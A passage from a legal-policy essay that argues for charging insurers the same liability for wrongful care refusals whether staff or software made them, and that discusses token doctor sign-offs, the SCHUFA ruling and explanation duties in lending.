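Deployers object that heavy liability will discourage them from using software that makes fewer mistakes than people do. The objection has merit if the law penalises mistakes by software more heavily than mistakes by people. Suppose an insurer's staff wrongly refuse care to 100 patients a year, and software would wrongly refuse 60 and save £50,000. If the insurer owes £1,000 for each mistake by the software but nothing for mistakes by its staff, using the software would add £60,000 in compensation and leave the insurer £10,000 worse off. The insurer would therefore keep its staff, and 40 more patients a year would be wrongly refused care.

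The law should charge the insurer for both kinds of mistake. The staff's errors would then cost £100,000 and the software's £60,000, so switching would save the insurer £90,000 in all. A rule that attaches liability to the wrongful refusal, whether staff or software made it, therefore favours the more accurate method. It also means the patient does not have to argue over whether the insurer's program counts as AI. Small deployers might still struggle to pay an occasional very large claim, but that is a reason for affordable insurance or a shared fund rather than for leaving the patient with the loss.

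Another criticism is that rules requiring human involvement reward token signatures. If the law requires only a doctor's approval, a doctor paid $120 an hour can sign in ten seconds for about 33 cents, while a four-minute review costs $8. An insurer that wants to comply as cheaply as possible will choose the signature, as Cigna's batch refusals suggest.

The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA partly resolves this, because it depends on how strongly the decision-maker draws on the score. But a high rate of agreement does not prove rubber-stamping, since a perfect reviewer would agree 95% of the time with a model that is right 95% of the time. Regulators could learn more by requiring insurers to test their reviewers with invented cases and report the results.

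Lawmakers could also give the doctor's signature no legal value, so that an insurer owes the same for a wrongful refusal whether or not a doctor approved it. The insurer would then pay for careful review only where the review prevents enough mistakes to justify its cost, and where it doesn't, wrongly refused patients would at least receive compensation. A court would have to decide whether the patient was entitled to the treatment, which it can usually do from the medical file and the policy, even if no record of the software's reasoning survives.

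The same rule would do little for the loan applicant, because nobody is entitled to a loan. A lender may refuse for any lawful reason, so a court that doesn't know the reason cannot tell whether the refusal was unlawful. Explanation duties and record-keeping therefore matter most for decisions like lending, where the deployer has a choice.
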